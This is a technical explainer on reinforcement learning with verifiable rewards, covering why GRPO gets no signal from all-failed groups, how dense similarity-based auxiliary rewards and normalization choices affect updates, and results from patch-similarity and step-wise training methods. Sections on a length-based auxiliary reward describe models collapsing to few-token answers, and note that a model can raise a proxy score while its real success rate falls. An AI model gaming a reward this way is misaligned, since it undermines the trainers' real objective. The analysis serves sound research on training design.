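# Dense auxiliary rewards for reinforcement learning on problems where every attempt fails

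## Why does a group of failed attempts teach the model nothing?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known final answer or programming tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training step then makes the successful attempts more likely. On hard problems, all the attempts often fail. They then receive the same mark, and a widely used training rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gets no learning signal from the problem. One remedy is a dense auxiliary reward, an extra graded score that can rank one failure above another, for instance by measuring how similar each attempt is to a known solution.

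### From a language model to a GRPO step

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that selects actions with certain probabilities. The problem x is the situation and the whole response y is the action. The probability of the response, π_θ(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where θ are the model's adjustable parameters. In RLVR, the reward is usually 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 if it does not, so the average reward on a problem is the model's success rate.

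A mark of 0 or 1 contains no instructions for improving the response. The policy gradient works around this by using only sampled responses and their rewards:

∇J(θ) = E[ A · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

J is the average reward, E denotes an average over responses sampled from the model, and ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the change in the parameters that makes response y more likely. A is the advantage, which raises the probability of the response when positive, lowers it when negative, and leaves it unchanged when zero. The simplest choice for A is the reward. Subtracting a baseline from it, roughly the reward expected on that problem, makes the gradient less noisy and keeps it correct on average.

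Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops that network and instead uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem as the baseline.

1. The trainer takes a problem and samples a group of G attempts from a recent frozen copy of the model. G is commonly 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, r_1 to r_G.
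3. The trainer computes the mean and the standard deviation (std) of these rewards and assigns attempt i the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Every token of attempt i receives the same A_i, and the parameters move in the direction that the advantages jointly indicate. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move in one step. Many versions also include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards an earlier reference model.

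Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The step shifts probability from the six failures towards the two successes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with binary rewards the update always reduces to one contrast: the average direction of the correct attempts minus the average direction of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. (Their proof sets aside clipping and the KL penalty.)

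### Where the signal disappears

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0, and A_i = (0 − 0) / (0 + ε) = 0 for each attempt. The update multiplies each attempt's direction by A_i, so the reward contributes nothing. In Bay and Yearick's terms, the contrast is missing one of its two sides because the group contains no correct attempt to move towards.

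Subtracting the mean removes the signal. The checker correctly reports that all eight attempts were wrong, but GRPO keeps only the differences between attempts. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. That matters a good deal once a small extra reward enters the group, but Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Groups Split* that it creates no advantage where the rewards are identical. Changing the value of a failure does not help either. If the checker gave −1 for every wrong answer, the mean would also be −1 and the differences would still be zero.

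*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same calculation gives zero for any shared reward c, since (c − c) / (0 + ε) = 0. A group in which every attempt succeeds (c = 1) therefore gives no update either. That is mostly a waste of computation, because the model already solves the problem. An all-failed group is a greater loss, because the model still has nearly everything to learn about that problem.

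Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *EP-GRPO* that if the trainer uses a KL penalty, an all-failed group can still change the model, but only by pulling it back towards its reference. When the penalty is set to zero, as in the runs by He and colleagues, such a group has no effect on the model. He and colleagues add that the usual charts of loss and accuracy look stable while this happens.

### The probability of a uniform group

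Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The two events exclude each other, so the probability of a uniform group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For hard problems, the first term is negligible. At a success rate of 1%, all 8 attempts in a group fail with probability 0.99^8, or 92%. With 64 attempts, the probability is still 0.99^64, or 53%.

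| Success rate p | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

When the success probability p is small, the chance of at least one success in a group of G attempts is close to G times p. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to describe hard problems as "discovery-limited". The model can't make progress on such a problem until it produces a first correct attempt. Doubling the group size roughly doubles the chance of finding one, but also doubles the compute needed.

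Zhou and colleagues consider the formula optimistic, because attempts at one problem tend to fail in similar ways. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) treats this dependence as negligible, because attempts at the HumanEval+ coding problems averaged about 400 tokens and diverged within the first 10 to 20. The second view seems right for ordinary sampling, since separate attempts by the same frozen model at the same problem are independent even when they look alike, and a low p already reflects their similarity.

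Putting an average success rate into the formula causes a larger error. If half the problems in a set have a success rate of 2% and the other half have a rate of zero, the average is 1%. The formula then gives 53% as the share of groups of 64 that fail entirely, but the true share is 64%. Real problem sets are uneven in this way, so a calculation from the average understates the number of all-failed groups.

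### Rarely solved or out of reach?

An all-failed group can come from a problem that the model solves once in fifty attempts or from one that it would not solve in a million. More sampling will eventually help with the first kind of problem but not the second. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every finite response some probability, so its chance of success, p, is almost never exactly zero. "Cannot solve" therefore means that the model would not succeed in any practical number of attempts.

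A group of failures is not enough to tell which case applies. A problem with a 31% success rate still produces eight failures in eight attempts about one time in twenty. Sixteen failures in sixteen attempts are about as likely at a success rate of 17%, and sixty-four in sixty-four at almost 5%. Bay and Yearick examined 215,608 problems from the Big-Math collection, each of which the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times, and found that 4.0% had no recorded success. They count these among the problems that give no signal at any group size. This treats an estimated success rate of zero as a true rate of zero, and some of those problems probably have a low but usable success rate.

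Ellison and colleagues correct for this when choosing training problems. They add half a success to the count and one attempt to the total, so four failures out of four give an estimated success rate of 10%. The predicted chance that all 8 attempts in a group fail then drops from 100% to 43%. Without the correction, the trained model was less accurate. They also ran a short training trial on 512 problems and used the change in success rates to predict which problems the model would start solving later. The problems with the highest and lowest predictions began the main run with similar chances of an all-failed group. That chance then fell for the problems with the highest predictions and stayed high for those with the lowest.

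Sometimes a whole group fails mainly because of the prompt rather than the difficulty of the problem. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a model of about one billion parameters tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Under one prompt, the model answered 0.08% of the questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of 8 fail entirely, and only about 40 groups in a run of 6,400 would provide any training signal. Many responses contained the required answer tags with no real answer inside, and one just repeated the question. Almost every group would have suggested that the model could not do arithmetic, yet a different prompt raised its accuracy to 18.3% with no further training. At that rate, about 80% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers.

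In *Stable-MM-R1*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) label a problem "Impossible" if all 16 attempts fail. When they add a hint from a stronger model, some attempts succeed on roughly 30% of the hard problems. This is weaker evidence than the GSM8K case, because success with a hint does not show that the model would ever have succeeded without one.

### How common the problem is and what it costs

Most published measurements count all uniform groups together, but *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the all-failed groups separately. The figures below are for mathematics, and all but the last come from GRPO training runs.

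| Source | Model and problems | G | Uniform groups | All-failed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Six Qwen2.5 models; 500 problems of medium difficulty | 8 | 28–45% | 24.8% (one 1.5B model) |
| Yu and colleagues | MATH, a set of competition problems | 8 | 58.8% | not separated |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B; 17,398 problems | 8 | 54.2% and 46.6% | not separated |
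| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B | 16 | not given | 33.6% and 24.4% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B on Big-Math; calculated from logged success rates | 8 | 44% | not separated |

In the runs that counted all-failed groups separately, roughly a quarter to a third of groups failed entirely. This share depends heavily on how well the problems suit the model, and harder problems would raise it. The 24.8% from He and colleagues is surprisingly high because they had selected problems that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 30 to 50% of the time. At those rates, the formula gives at most 6% all-failed groups. Either the solve rates spread out during training or the estimates used to select the problems were noisy.

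The share of uniform groups can rise even when the model isn't failing more often. In the run that Yu and colleagues logged, the share grew from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. They did not separate the groups that all failed from those that all succeeded, but Bay and Yearick also saw the share rise in a simulated run, because every attempt succeeded on a growing number of problems.

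The direct effect is wasted computation. Yu and colleagues count more than 46 million tokens in groups that gave no reward signal. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if every attempt fails on a share q of problems, the trainer must sample 1/(1 − q) times as many problems to keep the same number with at least one success. Their figures give a multiplier of about 1.5 for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. The multiplier is higher for a trainer who discards every uniform group and samples replacements, as *DAPO* (2025) does; He and colleagues measured 1.8 times as much sampling for that approach. Replacement keeps the batch full but teaches the model nothing about the problems it fails, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty.

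It is harder to establish whether all-failed groups also make the final model worse. Zhang and colleagues compared a stronger and a plainer version of GRPO at a series of checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint, they recorded each version's share of problems on which every attempt failed, and its test score divided by the better of the two versions' scores. The correlation between these two quantities was −0.86.

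That correlation does not show that all-failed groups caused the lower scores. A better model fails fewer problems and also scores higher on tests, so the two quantities partly measure the same ability. The comparison covers only two versions, which may differ in other ways. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so the data contain far less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. Because of the division, one version scores exactly 1 at every checkpoint, so the correlation largely reflects which version was ahead.

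The paper's own experiment suggests a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues' method makes extra attempts on failing problems, among other changes. On the 1.5B model, it cut the all-failed share from 33.6% to 26.1%, but average test accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 34.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 7B model, the share fell from 24.4% to 17.8% and accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.0%, a borderline difference. The method also used about half the computation, and that saving is better supported than the gain in accuracy.

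Over 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, He et al. found that the share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps correlated at −0.785 with final accuracy. This is more useful than a correlation between simultaneous measurements because it predicts a later result, but small models and badly matched problems would produce both uniform groups and low accuracy even if neither caused the other. He et al. also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the attempts are. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced uniform groups from 46% to 8%, but accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.5, so fewer uniform groups did not always mean higher accuracy.

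He and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from changing only the all-failed groups. They added artificial reward values to the mean and standard deviation of those groups, which gave every failed attempt the same negative advantage. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 58.6% to 63.2%, averaged over five runs of the 1.5B model. All-failed groups therefore seem to hold some usable signal, at least for that model, even when the trainer cannot rank one failure above another.

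## What happens when a small extra reward is added to a failed group?

He and colleagues' change gave every failed attempt the same negative advantage. A dense auxiliary reward goes further and treats some failures as better than others. The trainer gives each attempt a score s_i, such as its similarity to a reference solution on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a shaping coefficient λ and adds it to the binary reward r_i:

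R_i = r_i + λ s_i

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes λ almost completely, so the model receives a full-sized update based on the score alone. This happens even with a small λ such as 0.1, which makes a perfect score worth only a tenth of a correct answer.

### What is left when every attempt fails

The within-group variance of the combined reward has three parts:

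Var(R) = Var(r) + λ² Var(s) + 2λ Cov(r, s)

The first part measures how much the attempts differ in correctness, the second measures how much their auxiliary scores differ, and the third measures whether correct attempts also tend to have high scores. If all attempts fail, r is 0 throughout the group, so its variance and its covariance with s are both zero. Only λ² Var(s) remains, and the standard deviation of the rewards is λ times the standard deviation of the scores.

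Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) use this expansion in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* to justify adding a reward for varied wording. They keep the covariance term even for groups with identical correctness rewards, and conclude that a negative covariance could cancel the new variance. That cannot happen because a constant has zero covariance with any variable, so any difference between the added rewards makes the total variance positive.

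### Why λ cancels

With these rewards, the GRPO advantage in an all-failed group, including its tiny constant ε, becomes

A_i = λ(s_i − mean(s)) / (λ std(s) + ε) = (s_i − mean(s)) / (std(s) + ε/λ)

Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive this exact form in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* for groups in which every attempt earns the same answer reward. The coefficient appears only in the term ε/λ, which is negligible for ordinary settings.

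Suppose four failed attempts have similarities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying them by λ = 0.1 gives rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.0141. The last attempt's reward is 0.02 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.02 / 0.0141, or about 1.41. With λ = 0.01, the difference from the mean and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantage is the same.

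| Similarity | With division, λ = 0.1 | With division, λ = 0.01 | Mean only, λ = 0.1 | Mean only, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −0.02 | −0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

(Some training code divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the variance. The outer advantages are then ±1.22, and λ cancels in the same way.)

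An advantage of 1.41 is large for a wrong answer. If two of four attempts were correct, each correct attempt would get an advantage of only 1 without the extra reward. *TRiMS* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, points out that with binary rewards the squared advantages in a mixed group always add up to G. The same is true for any rewards that differ by much more than ε. An all-failed group whose scores differ only slightly therefore carries as much total weight as a group with correct attempts.

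Suppose instead that the last attempt succeeds, again with λ = 0.1. The rewards become 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 1.06, and the advantages become about −0.61, −0.56, −0.56 and 1.73. Without the similarity score, the advantages would have been −0.58 for each failure and 1.73 for the success, so similarity hardly matters. A similarity gap of 0.2 between two failures produced an advantage gap of 1.41 in the all-failed group, but produces a gap of only 0.045 here. As intended, the coefficient keeps the effect of similarity small in mixed groups, where the difference between right and wrong sets the scale. It doesn't do this in all-failed groups, which are the ones the trainer introduced the extra reward for.

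### When the cancellation holds

Changing λ barely affects the advantages as long as the spread of the auxiliary reward, λ std(s), is much larger than ε. With ε at one millionth, a common setting, λ in the example would have to fall to about 0.000007 to halve the advantages. Lowering it much further would nearly eliminate the signal, so adjusting λ is a poor way to soften the update. The signal also disappears, whatever the value of λ, if the scores become identical, for instance because every attempt reaches the maximum.

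The auxiliary reward must also dominate any other reward that varies among the failures. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves the cancellation for agents that also lose reward for invalid actions, and tests it in training runs that a later section describes. The advantages depend only on the scores when the scores vary much more than the penalties, and only on the penalties when the penalties vary much more. λ affects the balance only when the two spreads are similar.

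For instance, suppose the attempt with similarity 0.6 breaks a formatting rule and loses 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the four advantages become 0.15, 0.76, 0.76 and −1.68. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.55, 0.59, 0.59 and −1.73. The attempt closest to the solution is now the most strongly discouraged, and reducing λ only increases the formatting penalty's share of the update.

The largest possible advantage also grows with the number of rewards normalized together. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed 1.73, however extreme the outlier. Wang's agents take up to 50 steps per attempt, and the training code normalizes the rewards of all steps in a group together. With up to 200 rewards in the pool, a single advantage can in principle reach about 14.

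### Keeping λ by subtracting only the mean

Mean-only centering leaves out the division, so the advantage in an all-failed group is λ(s_i − mean(s)). In the right-hand columns of the table, this gives ±0.02 for λ = 0.1 and ±0.002 for λ = 0.01. If the last attempt succeeds, its mean-only advantage is 0.77, almost forty times the 0.02 that the best failure gets in the all-failed group. The trainer can therefore use λ to set how much a near miss counts relative to a success. But if λ is very small, the all-failed group has almost as little influence as it did without the extra reward.

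*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO with mean-only centering, using a deliberately bad auxiliary reward. Each attempt lost up to λ for length, so the shortest failure scored highest. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct began with about 71.5% accuracy on GSM8K. After 40 steps of ordinary GRPO, accuracy was 5.5% with λ = 0.1, 8.0% with λ = 0.3 (an average of four runs) and 0% with λ = 0.5. The model's responses had shrunk to a few tokens. With mean-only centering and λ = 0.3, accuracy stayed at 71.8%. On the harder MATH problems, a 7B model fell to 0% under GRPO but rose from 51.2% to 67.5% under mean-only centering.

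Yu's arithmetic explains the difference. In an all-failed group with rewards between −0.30 and −0.05, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about ±1.4. Subtracting only the mean gives about ±0.12 in that group and about ±0.7 in a mixed group. Larger values of the coefficient λ sped up the collapse, which fits the theory because λ still affects advantages in mixed groups.

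The mean-only results come from single runs, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance alone. It is less clear which groups caused the collapse. Yu attributes it to all-failed groups, and accuracy held at 75.4% when the trainer kept the division but zeroed the advantages in every group with uniform outcomes. But that change also zeroed the advantages in groups where every attempt succeeded. λ cancels in those groups too, and the length penalty favors the shortest correct answer. A model that starts at 71.5% probably produces many such groups.

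Mean-only centering makes a failed group's contribution to the update small only relative to the mixed groups in the same batch. Most trainers use the Adam optimizer, which rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, and Yu notes that this largely cancels a uniform change in scale. If nearly every group in every batch fails, Adam can restore much of the size that a small λ was supposed to remove. Mean-only centering therefore offers the most protection when the training set also contains problems that the model sometimes solves.

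*TRiMS* subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A small λ then keeps the advantages in failed groups small, as long as the batch contains both successes and failures. If the whole batch fails, the batch's standard deviation is also proportional to λ, so λ cancels again.

### Is the division a mistake?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed out that, even with plain binary rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. It called this a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length, so comparing it with the original GRPO does not isolate the effect of the standard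 deviation.

Bay and Yearick calculated the size of the bias for binary rewards. In the limit of very large groups, GRPO weights a small gain in the success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 4.6 for a problem with a 5% success rate and 2 for one with a 50% success rate. Mean-only centering gives both a weight of 1, so it maximizes the plain average success rate.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the trainer wants. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 problems with realistic difficulties and binary rewards. The hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99% with division by the standard deviation and 88% without it. Each simulated problem had its own parameter, so, unlike in a language model, progress on one could not affect another. Still, the result shows a real disadvantage of mean-only centering on hard problems. In a group of eight with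 a single success, the update is 66% as large as for an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% as large under mean-only centering. The model then learns less from the rare first success that an auxiliary reward is supposed to produce.

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the step size. A large step is safe where the objective has low curvature, meaning that its slope changes slowly as the parameters move, but can overshoot where the curvature is high. For a simplified policy and binary rewards, they proved that the curvature on each problem is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of the reward. Problems with little variance can therefore tolerate larger steps, which the division provides. Under further assumptions, including that different problems do not interfere with each other, the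 division gives a better guaranteed rate of convergence than subtracting the mean alone.

Their experiments partly support this. With a 1.5B model on GSM8K, the division led mean-only centering by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones by step 300. The lead later narrowed but did not disappear. With a 7B model that had already solved most of its training problems, the final difference between the two rules was within the variation between runs. Ge and colleagues expected this, since the remaining problems were too similar for different step sizes to matter.

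The defence of dividing by the standard deviation does not apply to an all-failed group with an auxiliary reward. With binary rewards, the standard deviation reflects how often the model succeeds. In the failed group, it reflects how much the similarity scores vary, on a scale the trainer chose. Dividing by it may well give a sensible step size for raising similarity, but it ignores how much similarity should matter compared with correctness.

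Dividing by the standard deviation has also caused problems with other dense rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The differences in quality are much larger in the first group, yet the division gives both groups the same advantages. In the paper's experiments, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise. When the true qualities are close together, the division enlarges the noise as well as the differences in quality. Removing it improved results with a dense, noisy reward but made little difference with a sparse, noise-free one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of a problem's normalized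 update. For a given amount of noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the problem's rewards.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation can also fail. *GDPO* (2026) describes a 1.5B model trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, and GRPO without the division produced it 0% of the time. Accuracy on the calls was almost the same (30.2% with the division and 29.3% without). Subtracting only the mean preserves the relative sizes of the rewards, so the model may never learn a reward that is too small relative to the other.

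This evidence suggests that the division is useful when differences in reward mostly reflect success and failure, but risky when they come entirely from a small added score. A trainer who adds such a score and keeps the division needs another way to limit the score's effect in failed groups.

### Variance is not information

Restoring the variance produces an update again, but that update may not improve the model. If a random number generator had assigned the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to the four failures, the advantages would still be −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Over many groups, random updates cancel on average because they are unrelated to the content of the attempts, but in any single step they add noise to what the model learns from other problems.

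For a score to help, steps that raise it must also raise the chance of success. To a first approximation, a small step of size η that increases the average score changes the success rate p by

Δ log p ≈ η · E[∇ log π_θ(y | x) | y is correct] · ∇E[s]

The first factor after η is the average direction that makes correct responses more likely, and the second is the direction that raises the average score. The success rate rises if the two point broadly the same way, but if they point in opposite directions, the model gets better at earning the score and worse at solving the problem. Progress can also remain invisible for a long time because the formula describes a proportional change. A success rate of one in a million must double more than thirteen times to reach one in a hundred. Until then, almost every group still fails, so the checker's results don't show whether raising the score is also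 raising the success rate.

Yu also tried giving the highest score to the longest wrong answer instead of the shortest, with the same λ = 0.3 and the same division. Accuracy after 40 steps was 73.6%, and training did not collapse. With a score that favored wrong answers in the correct format, accuracy ended at 74.5%. These are single runs, but they suggest that amplification alone did not cause the collapse, and that the rewarded shortcut also had to destroy the answer, as cutting a response to a few tokens does.

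Even a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a score contains useful information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of the benefit disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

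Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. One explanation is GRPO's clipping. As *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes, clipping lets the probabilities of already likely tokens rise by larger absolute amounts. Random rewards could then strengthen habits that happen to suit mathematics. Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third explanation is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and strong models can improve under random rewards for other reasons.

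A convincing test therefore compares the real score with a meaningless one. Gwak and Ritter did this in a related setting, where the trainer rewards attempts that agree with the group's most common answer and an extra score ranks the agreeing attempts. Their best score beat a random one by 1.23 percentage points across several benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 2.54, so it remains uncertain whether the information in the score helps beyond the variation it adds. They also describe a stricter control, which shuffles the real scores among the attempts being ranked. In an all-failed group, shuffling the scores among all the attempts would leave the mean, the variance and the set of advantages the same, and change only which attempt receives which advantage.

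## How is closeness to a known solution turned into a reward?

Many hard problems come with a reference solution, such as the patch that fixed a bug or a worked answer from a stronger model. A trainer can use each attempt's similarity to the reference as its score s_i. Some methods count matching characters, words or function arguments, while others measure the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. Most methods use this score as the main reward, with a penalty or bonus for format, instead of adding it to a correctness check. This choice matters little in an all-failed group, because the score decides the ranking either way, but it matters much more when a correct attempt looks nothing like the reference.

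### The matching-blocks ratio

A common way to compare two texts comes from difflib, a module in Python's standard library:

R = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the two texts, and M is the number of characters in their matching blocks. To find the blocks, the algorithm looks for the longest unbroken run of characters that both texts contain. It then searches the text to the left of that run and the text to the right in the same way, until nothing more matches. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no characters in common score 0.

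The longest run shared by "abcd" and "bcde" is "bcd", with three characters, and nothing else matches. The texts have eight characters between them, so the ratio is 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75. Order also affects the score. "abcd" and "cdab" contain the same letters, but only one pair, "ab" or "cd", can count as a match, so they score 0.5. Padding lowers the score as well. An attempt that contains the whole reference plus the same amount of unrelated text scores 0.67, the same as an attempt that contains half of the reference and nothing else.

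The ratio is cheap to compute and needs no test environment, but it has no access to meaning. Suppose the correct line of a program is `if i < n:`. An attempt that writes `if i <= n:` lets a loop run one step too far, yet it scores 0.95. An attempt that writes `if n > i:` is correct and scores 0.56. (For sequences of 200 or more elements, Python's version also ignores very common elements by default, which can distort a character-by-character comparison of long texts unless the trainer turns this off.)

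### Comparing software patches

SWE-RL, a training method from 2025, uses this ratio to teach models to repair software. The model reads a bug report and the relevant code and proposes a patch. Its reward is the similarity between that patch and the reference patch from the project's history.

SWE-RL compared the graded score with an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the two patches are identical and 0 otherwise. When the prompt included the files that needed editing, the model trained on similarity fixed 34.8% of bugs and the model trained on exact match fixed 29.0%. Both produced correctly formatted patches about 95% of the time, so formatting doesn't explain the gap. Programmers can write the same fix in many ways, so the average exact-match reward was still close to zero at the end of training and nearly every group had been an all-failed group.

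This is good evidence that a graded score can make training work when the binary reward is almost always zero. But exact match is a weak baseline, since it rejects a working patch that differs only in a variable name. The experiment did not include a reward based on running the project's tests, which would accept that patch.

Training on patch similarity also improved skills that have little to do with copying patches. The model correctly predicted the output of 75.5% of short programs, up from 61.9%. Its score on MATH rose from 63.2% to 73.7% under a strict answer format, but most of that gain came from better formatting, since the score rose only from 70.9% to 73.7% when the grader accepted a second format.

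Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, chose a similarity reward for practical reasons. Running a patch against tests requires a separate software environment for each project, and earlier work that did so had trained on only about 10,000 problems. Their reward has four cases:

- 1 if the patch matches the reference exactly
- 0 if the patch leaves the code unchanged
- −1 if the software cannot parse the patch
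- otherwise, the probability that a second language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, answers "yes" when asked whether the two patches mean the same thing

Unchanged code gets zero so that an attempt can't earn a reward by doing nothing. If the buggy line was `if i <= n:`, a character comparison of the finished code with the known solution would give the unchanged code 0.95.

Wang and colleagues call the second model's score "semantic similarity" and compare it with lexical similarity, which depends only on the text. They also tried setting every score below 0.5 to zero. The percentages are averages over four attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports.

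| Reward | Fixed, given the right files | Fixed, given the top four files from a search |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical, below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic, below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the improvement in the third row that lexical scores below 0.5 guide training poorly. This is plausible, since a patch that shares little text with the known solution may be wrong or may fix the bug in another way, and the lexical score cannot distinguish these cases. But the improvement is only 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, or about four and eight extra fixes in 2,000 attempts, which could easily be chance. Semantic similarity outperforms lexical similarity by somewhat more, 0.4 and 1.1 points without the cutoff, though the difference is still modest.

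If all the attempts in a group score below 0.5, the cutoff sets them all to zero, which makes the group uniform again and removes the signal that the similarity score was supposed to provide. This probably happened often, because the training set contained only problems on which fewer than four of eight sampled patches had scored above 0.5. Yet the cutoff did not make the lexical reward perform worse. The model may have learned very little from the ranking of patches that were all far from the reference.

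In the full training pipeline, which used the semantic reward without the cutoff, this stage raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 39.6% to 43.1%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 31.6% to 37.2%. The stage also taught the models to work with longer inputs, so the semantic reward does not account for the whole gain.

### Rewarding one step at a time

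A worked solution to a mathematics problem is harder to compare than a patch. An attempt can take a different turn early on and share little text with the reference afterwards, even if much of its reasoning is sound. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by splitting the reference into steps. Their method, SRL, works as follows:

1. A stronger model solves the problem in a series of numbered steps.
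2. The trainer turns each step except the last into a separate exercise. The prompt contains the problem and all the expert's earlier steps.
3. The model reasons privately in a marked section and then writes the next step.
4. The trainer computes 2M/T between the model's step and the expert's step. The private reasoning does not affect the score. If the response breaks the required format, its reward is −1.
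5. GRPO compares the attempts at that step with one another.

Because the reasoning isn't scored, the model can reach the expert's step in its own way. SRL never checks the final answer, so the model can learn from problems it has never solved. But the model must already be able to write a coherent next step, and the solution must divide cleanly into steps.

The format penalty has a large effect on the advantages of the whole group. Suppose three attempts have similarities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a fourth breaks the format and gets −1. Their advantages are 0.24, 0.56, 0.88 and −1.69. Even the least similar of the three gets a positive advantage, so the update mainly teaches the model to follow the format. Once the model does so reliably, no attempt is penalized and attempts are ranked by similarity.

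Wang and colleagues found that a penalty of this size can do harm. When training on programming problems, they gave −1 to attempts whose reasoning switched out of the prompt's language. Coding performance got worse, so they changed the reward to 0, the same as for a wrong answer. They attribute the drop to groups in which every attempt was either wrong or mixed languages. In those groups, the penalty makes GRPO reinforce the wrong answers simply because they stayed in one language.

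Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 difficult problems with solutions from DeepSeek R1. They tested it on three mathematics competitions (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) and a larger problem set, Minerva Math. Their average combines seven scores. Each competition contributes two, one from a single "greedy" response, in which the model always picks the most likely token, and one averaged over 32 randomly sampled responses. Minerva Math contributes only a greedy score. The last column below averages only the three 32-response scores, which are less sensitive to chance.

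| Training | Published average | Average of the 32-response scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| Supervised training on R1's reasoning | 16.6 | 12.0 |
| RLVR | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 | 23.5 |
| SRL, keeping low-variance groups | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| SRL | 27.6 | 23.9 |
| SRL, then RLVR | 28.3 | 24.7 |

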